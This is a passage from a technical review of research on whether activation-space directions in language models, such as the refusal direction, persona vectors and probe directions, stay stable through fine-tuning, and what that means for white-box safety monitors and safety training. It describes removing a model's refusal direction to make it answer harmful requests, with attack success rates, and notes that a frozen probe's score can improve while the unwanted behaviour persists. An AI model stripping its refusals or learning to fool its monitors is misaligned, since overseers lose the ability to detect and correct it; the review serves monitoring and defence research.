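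These successors went through much more training than Duan's adapters, so the amount of training can't explain why Duan found larger losses. One likely reason is that the probes used different token positions. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw text, and Shire and Kim averaged over all tokens of the prompt or of the user's message. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes from a base model transfer well at positions within the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The choice of layer also matters. Duan counted all six layers, while the other two studies chose layers where their probes worked well. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw the AUC fall by up to 0.106.

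The stage of training may also matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions that represent whether a model recognises it is being tested, in OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The directions were almost identical after each of three successive stages of post-training, with cosines of at least 0.998, but they were 44 and 34 degrees, respectively, from those in the base models. In Shire and Kim's tests, thresholds also stayed fairly accurate through the later stages of post-training. Developers who train a monitor after the first of these stages may therefore have less to repair in it later, at least for these model families.

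### Describing activations by their angles to other texts

Realignment needs a new matrix after every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make the probe's input more stable instead. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called *anchors*, and describe each new text by its angles to them:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

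A probe then takes these k angles as input instead of the activation itself. The vector h is the activation at one layer in the *local* version and the concatenated activations of several layers in the *global* version. The angles have the same format in every model, so the same probe can even be used on an unrelated model.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on two Qwen2.5 models, then quantised the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the resulting loss in AUC points (hundredths), averaged over six layers for the ordinary and local probes.

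| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Local angles | Global angles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, quantisation | 2.3 to 3.6 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 7B, quantisation | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 3B, refusal fine-tuning | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| 7B, refusal fine-tuning | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

Fine-tuning again damaged the monitors much more than quantisation did. Bakker and Louizos used the same collection of prompts as Duan's refusal monitor, which had been the most stable of the four. A monitor's fragility therefore also depends on the fine-tuning data and on how one averages the results.

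The global angles greatly reduced the losses, but the local angles increased them in the 7B model. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reading six layers together rather than from the angles. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

These tests used anchor activations from the model before the update. Recomputing them with the updated model roughly halved the losses of the local probes in the 7B model but often increased those of the global probes. With 512 fine-tuning examples, the global loss in the 3B model rose from 3.3 to 5.8 points in one setting and from 3.6 to 6.5 in another. Recomputing the anchors would fully correct for a rotation, because texts and anchors would move together and every angle would stay the same, so these updates must have done more than rotate the activations.

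A probe transferred to an unrelated model can do little better than chance. One probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct had an AUC of 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79.

### Tracking misalignment with directions from the base model

Directions from before fine-tuning can still be useful afterwards, although the results so far might suggest otherwise. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) successfully used such directions to detect *emergent misalignment* during training without repeatedly testing the model's behaviour. Emergent misalignment means that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations.

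They chose seven traits, namely honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original chat model system prompts that express the trait and others that contradict it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction d. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated

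trait drift = (average activation now − average activation before fine-tuning) · d

Repeating this for all seven traits gives each checkpoint seven numbers. A random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) learned from earlier fine-tuning runs how these numbers relate to the share of misaligned answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

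On three new fine-tuning datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones, with an AUC of 0.989. It rarely gave advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the model's behaviour crossed the limit.

The old directions work here because the monitor measures the drift that would disrupt an ordinary probe. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. The scores of a frozen probe with weights w all change by w·δ, which makes its threshold wrong. The trait monitor measures δ·d, the shift along its trait direction d. It also scores a whole checkpoint rather than a single text, so averaging over 115 prompts removes most of the variation between texts.

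The honesty direction doesn't have to keep its exact meaning for the monitor to work, because the random forest learns from labelled runs what movement along each direction predicts. But the choice of directions matters. A monitor using seven directions for traits such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven random directions missed 43.9%. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits taken from base checkpoints still steer the behaviour of the final OLMo 3 chat model.

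Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on LoRA adapters, and it worked less well when they fine-tuned all the weights instead. The AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Full fine-tuning produced its drift within about 10 steps, compared with roughly 60 for the adapters, so the old calibration no longer fitted, much like the thresholds in Shire and Kim's tests.

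On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest from the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and one calibrated on the Qwen model's own runs missed 16.4% of them. If the model was already misaligned when fine-tuning began, the monitor failed, and recalibration didn't make it reliable.

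## Safety training that anchors, freezes or re-estimates a concept direction

A monitor uses a concept direction after the model has been updated, but some safety training methods use one during the update. They hold activations in place along the direction, remove it so that the model must work without it, or add it so that the model is less likely to learn it. The weights that produce the direction change during training, so the results of these methods are indirect evidence of how stable a direction is and how stable it needs to be.

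### The refusal direction and its drift

Most of this work uses the *refusal direction*. To compute it at a given layer, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a chat model, record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and subtract the averages:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

They then usually scale r to length 1. In earlier experiments, adding r to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing the activations' component along r could make it answer harmful ones.

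In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked r while instruction-tuning three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). They trained for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At several checkpoints, they recomputed r in every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original r.

The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch and only mildly in the last five. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the late layers. Du and colleagues show the size of the drift only in a graph and don't compare it with an estimate of noise.

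The noise could change the estimated direction considerably. Suppose the true difference between the two class averages is 10 units long, and single activations typically lie 20 units from their class average. With 100 prompts per class, the error in the estimated difference has an expected squared length of 400/100 + 400/100 = 8. Two estimates from the same model, using separate sets of prompts, would then have a cosine of about 100/(100 + 8) = 0.93, so they would be about 22 degrees apart.

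Du and colleagues probably used the same prompts at every checkpoint, in which case much of this error cancels out, since an unchanged model would give the same r each time. The cancellation becomes incomplete once training changes how the model processes individual prompts, so some of the measured drift may be specific to the prompts they chose. I expect most of the early drift is real, but I can't tell from the graph how much of it is. Computing r separately from two halves of the prompts at each checkpoint would give a baseline for how much r varies with the choice of prompts. Tracking an unrelated direction, such as formal versus casual language, through the same training would show whether refusal drifts more than other concepts.

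The choice of prompts used to compute a direction can matter. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested removing a fixed direction while the model runs, to make it refuse fewer harmless requests. When they computed the direction from a different dataset but kept the same weights, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 86% to 64%.

### Anchoring activations along the old direction

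To limit the drift, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α × sum over layers and answer tokens of |r·h_now − r·h_original|

Here r is the original refusal direction, and h_now and h_original are the current and original models' activations on the same training text.

This penalises movement along r rather than rotation of r. Suppose harmless requests are centred on (−1, 0) and harmful ones on (1, 0), so that r is (1, 0). If training subtracts 2 from the first coordinate of every text, the harmful requests end up where the harmless ones used to be. The model may start answering them, even though r hasn't turned. If training instead moves only the harmful requests, to (1, 1), r turns by 27 degrees, but the penalty is zero because no position along the old r has changed. In practice, the penalty also reduced the rotation, especially in the late layers.

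Du and colleagues tried a weak penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training and a strong one (α of 1 or 2) only in the first epochs, followed by ordinary training. They also combined the strong early penalty with 1,000 safety examples. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over six sets of harmful requests.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
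| Ordinary instruction tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

None of these versions scored more than 0.4 percentage points below ordinary tuning on the reasoning task. Applying a strong penalty throughout training made the models even safer, but they learned less.

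Attack success is low in the last row largely because of the safety examples. In Llama 2, the safety examples without the penalty reduced attack success to 35.3%, so the penalty clearly helped too. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, the closest comparison is SWAT, which controls which modules learn first and doesn't use the refusal direction. With the same safety examples, SWAT reduced attack success to 11.0% on Llama 3 and 20.9% on Qwen2, nearly as low as with the penalty.

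Du and colleagues take their results as strong evidence that drift is a key cause of the safety loss. But they didn't test a penalty along a random direction, and holding activations near their original values along *any* direction might preserve some refusals. The results therefore don't isolate the role of r.

The penalty was mainly needed early on, while the direction was drifting fastest. After the strong early phase, keeping a light penalty changed attack success by only about 3 points in either direction.

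A more general way to limit drift doesn't require choosing a concept. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses singular value decomposition, which splits each original weight matrix W₀ into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The method protects the strongest 768 of each by adding

λ × ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

to the loss, where U holds the protected output directions and V the protected input directions. The rest of the matrix can change freely. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, its average score on maths tests was 39.2, compared with 37.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its average on other tests was 53.4, compared with 52.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.1 before any. The safety score hardly benefited (70.5 compared with 70.3, and 73.0 originally). That isn't surprising, since a concept that depends on weaker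 directions gets no protection.

### Freezing one direction for the whole of training

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, wanted a model that still refuses after an attacker removes its refusal direction. Their method, *DeepRefusal*, computes candidate directions for every layer and several token positions, then keeps the one that best causes refusals when added and best prevents them when removed. This direction stays fixed while the model trains.

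During training, the method randomly removes the direction from the activations:

h′ = h − Q × M × (r·h) r

Training removes the direction wherever Q and M are both 1. Q is set to 1 or 0 at random for each layer, and M for each token in that layer. If each has a probability of 0.5 of being 1, the direction is removed from about a quarter of the combinations of layer and token. The model has to learn to refuse harmful requests despite these removals. In some examples, the answer begins with 20 to 25 harmful tokens, and the model has to learn to stop and refuse.

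In Llama 3 8B, attacks that removed the original refusal direction succeeded 92.5% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. MMLU accuracy barely changed (63.8% to 63.6%), but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and a conversation quality rating fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. The model also refused 29% of harmless requests that sound harmful. Even after this training, requests disguised as code succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B.

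Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, but found the result very unstable. The new direction often failed to both induce and suppress refusal. Attacks that removed the model's current refusal direction succeeded 75.8% of the time against a Llama 3 model trained with recomputed directions, compared with 0.2% for the model trained with a fixed one.

This comparison may be partly confounded. The model with recomputed directions also failed 76.2% of the time when an attacker supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. A model trained on such beginnings, with no directions removed, failed only 3.0% of the time. Either recomputing the direction somehow cancelled the benefit of those examples, or the two runs differed in some other way.

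In the same experiments, Xie and colleagues attacked each trained model by removing either the *original* model's refusal direction or one recomputed from the trained model. This is better evidence of where refusal is located than a cosine, because it tests which direction controls the behaviour. Before training, removing the original direction gave attack success rates of 92.5% for Llama 3, 90.4% for Llama 2 and 78.9% for Gemma.

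| Model and training | Success when removing the original direction | Success when removing the recomputed direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, ordinary refusal training | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Gemma, ordinary refusal training | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2, ordinary refusal training | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3, CircuitBreaker | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3, DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 0.0% |
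| Llama 2, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |

After ordinary refusal training, the original direction still controlled most refusals in Llama 3 and Gemma. In Llama 2, it had lost most of its influence, but a recomputed direction worked well. This is fairly good evidence that the direction can drift enough to matter for behaviour, and that the amount of drift differs greatly between models.

DeepRefusal had a similar effect on Llama 2. The model's refusals no longer depended on the direction that training had removed, but they still depended partly on a different direction.

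After training with CircuitBreaker, which teaches a model to suppress harmful activations, the recomputed direction controlled refusal more than the original one did in Llama 2 and Gemma, but much less in Llama 3. Attacks using the recomputed direction succeeded 66.0% of the time in Llama 2, compared with 7.9% for the original, and 39.5% of the time in Gemma, compared with 27.8%. A difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets of prompts on average, and in Llama 3 that may no longer have been what made the model refuse.

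### Recomputing the direction as the model changes

Dabas and colleagues had a different goal. Their method, *ACTOR*, trains models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound harmful. It takes the layer that best separates harmful from harmless requests and computes the refusal direction R there, without scaling it to length 1. The part of an activation a that lies along R is

P(a) = (R·a / ‖R‖²) R

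Training then moves each activation towards a target:

target for harmless requests = a − α P(a)

target for harmful requests = a + α P(a)

loss = 1 − cosine between the new activation and its target

For example, let R be (2, 0) and α be 0.1. A harmless request at (3, 4) gets the target (2.7, 4), and one at (1, 4) gets (0.9, 4). The first request looks more like one to refuse, so it gets a larger shift. When Dabas and colleagues instead shifted all requests by the same amount, the model produced nonsense.

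After every K training steps, ACTOR recomputes R from the current model. These are the results, with the share of harmful requests refused as a check on safety:

| Model | Harmless requests answered, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

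MMLU scores changed by less than half a point.

Dabas and colleagues credit part of this success to updating the direction. They compared ACTOR with methods that use a fixed direction, the best of which got Llama 2 7B to answer 86.4% of the harmless requests. But those methods intervene while the model runs instead of training it, so the comparison doesn't show how much recomputing R helped. ACTOR also trained for only three epochs on a few hundred requests, at a low learning rate, so the direction may hardly have moved. If so, a frozen direction would have done about as well.

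The choice of layer had a much more visible effect. Training at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B produced the improvement in the table, while training at layer 5 or 25 left the model answering about 61% of harmless requests.

These results are consistent with the instability that Xie and colleagues saw. ACTOR leaves the refusal mechanism in place and changes which requests trigger it, so a recomputed direction should still be meaningful. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse without the direction. If that works, the difference of means may gradually lose its connection to refusal, which would make it a poor guide for further training.

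### Training with a probe's score

Developers can also use a probe to supply the training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the model writes an answer, a probe scores each token, and training tries to lower the score. With a linear probe, the loss is

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × change in the model's predictions on ordinary text

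where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful or dishonest text. The researchers compared frozen probes, probes that they trained a little further after every update of the model, and probes that they retrained from scratch after every update.

A frozen probe's score can improve during training while the behaviour it was meant to measure persists. When the probes were continuously updated, the behaviour also improved. On 100 prompts that pressure a model to lie, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several. The model kept its general abilities.

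For harmfulness, the researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed and a Mistral 7B model with no moderation mechanism. Both became much less harmful but rarely refused outright. Instead, they often reinterpreted a dangerous request as harmless or produced broken text, because the probe's score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

The directions of the updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from the original direction, so some were almost unrelated to it. Harmfulness was still about as easy to read as before. After training with a continuously updated linear probe, a new linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

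Some of that rotation may be noise, because many different directions can separate two classes when activations have thousands of dimensions.

The probe-trained models also depended little on the usual refusal direction. Removing it from the ordinary Llama 3 chat model raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same removal changed the scores of models trained with continuously updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07, because those models avoided harmful answers mostly by means other than refusal.

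### Supplying or blocking a trait throughout fine-tuning

Other methods use a direction found beforehand to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. One kind of direction is a *persona vector*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes as a difference between two groups' average activations that represents a character trait. *Preventative steering* adds this vector to the residual stream while the model trains on data that shows the trait:

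h′ = h + c × v

Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to encode it. Developers then remove the vector before they use the model.

In an independent audit, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this with sycophancy and hallucination in three models. Earlier tests had recommended the method because it preserves MMLU accuracy, and the audit also found that accuracy nearly unchanged. But it suppressed the traits only partly. Without steering, the fine-tuned models had trait scores between 89% and 100%. At the strongest setting, the scores were:

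| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The remaining trait may have formed along other directions, or the added vector may have been too weak to remove the incentive to learn it. Tang and colleagues didn't test which explanation was correct. Each number also comes from a single run.

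The vectors affected more than their own traits. Hallucination steering reduced the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. Hallucination itself changed much less, although fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently already damaged refusals. A vector named after one trait may therefore be partly entangled with refusal.

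Removing directions during training can have a stronger effect than adding them. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found directions in Qwen2.5-14B that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the residual stream throughout training, none of its answers were misaligned. When the same number of random directions were removed instead, the rate was 27.5%.

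But the model also didn't give the bad advice it was trained to give. So the experiment doesn't show that one can block the general trait while keeping the narrow behaviour, or that a model that did learn the narrow behaviour wouldn't have developed the trait in some other way.

Nadaf also removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, which eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have depended on other directions, or removal at run time may be a weaker intervention. The weights were harder to control than the activations. Preventing weight updates along the directions made almost no difference to misalignment (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Nadaf also tried to remove the directions from the weights of an already misaligned model and then recomputed them. About 97% of what the search found lay in the space that the edit was meant to clear, so the trait hadn't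 moved; the edit had failed to remove it.

The most direct evidence that a trait can form outside the chosen directions comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They selected a small, fixed set of SAE features in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature could cause misalignment when they changed it in the original model and reduce misalignment when they changed it the other way in a misaligned one. For features that become more active with misalignment, their penalty during fine-tuning was

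penalty = λ × sum over features of max(0, activity now − original activity)²

with the difference reversed for features that become less active. It is zero unless a feature moves in the misaligned direction.

At one penalty strength, penalizing a fixed set of features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six fine-tuning topics, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. When training continued for much longer than normal, misalignment returned, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that it now ran through other features or layers.

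A direction found in one fine-tuned model can also be wrong for another from the start. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) removed two misalignment directions, in separate tests, from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code made it *more* misaligned, although both models had started from the same base model. The two training sets had produced different directions, which could be mistaken for drift.

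### Why a drifting direction can still be useful

A direction can be somewhat inaccurate and still be useful. Suppose the direction that controls a behaviour rotates by an angle θ, but a method keeps using the old direction. Adding the old direction still has cos θ times the intended effect along the new one. Removing the old direction removes a fraction cos² θ of the signal that later components read along the new one.

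| Rotation | Effect of adding the old direction | Signal removed with the old direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 87% | 75% |
| 60° | 50% | 25% |
| 90° | 0% | 0% |

A drift of 30 degrees therefore weakens these interventions but doesn't defeat them, at least if the behaviour depends on a single direction.

Also, the direction only has to be accurate while the method uses it. Du and colleagues' method gave most of its benefit in the first epochs, when the current direction was still closest to the original. ACTOR and the continuously updated probes follow the model as it changes, so they can keep working after the original direction is no longer useful.

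DeepRefusal's training is meant to make the old direction lose its influence. The direction has to control refusal at the beginning, because otherwise removing it wouldn't teach the model to refuse without it.

So training methods can succeed even if a concept's location doesn't stay fixed, provided the direction influences the behaviour for long enough to give a useful training signal. But the same direction may no longer matter in the finished model, so testing only that direction can miss a weakness. After Llama 2 was trained with DeepRefusal, no attacks succeeded when the original direction was removed, but 37% succeeded when the recomputed direction was removed.
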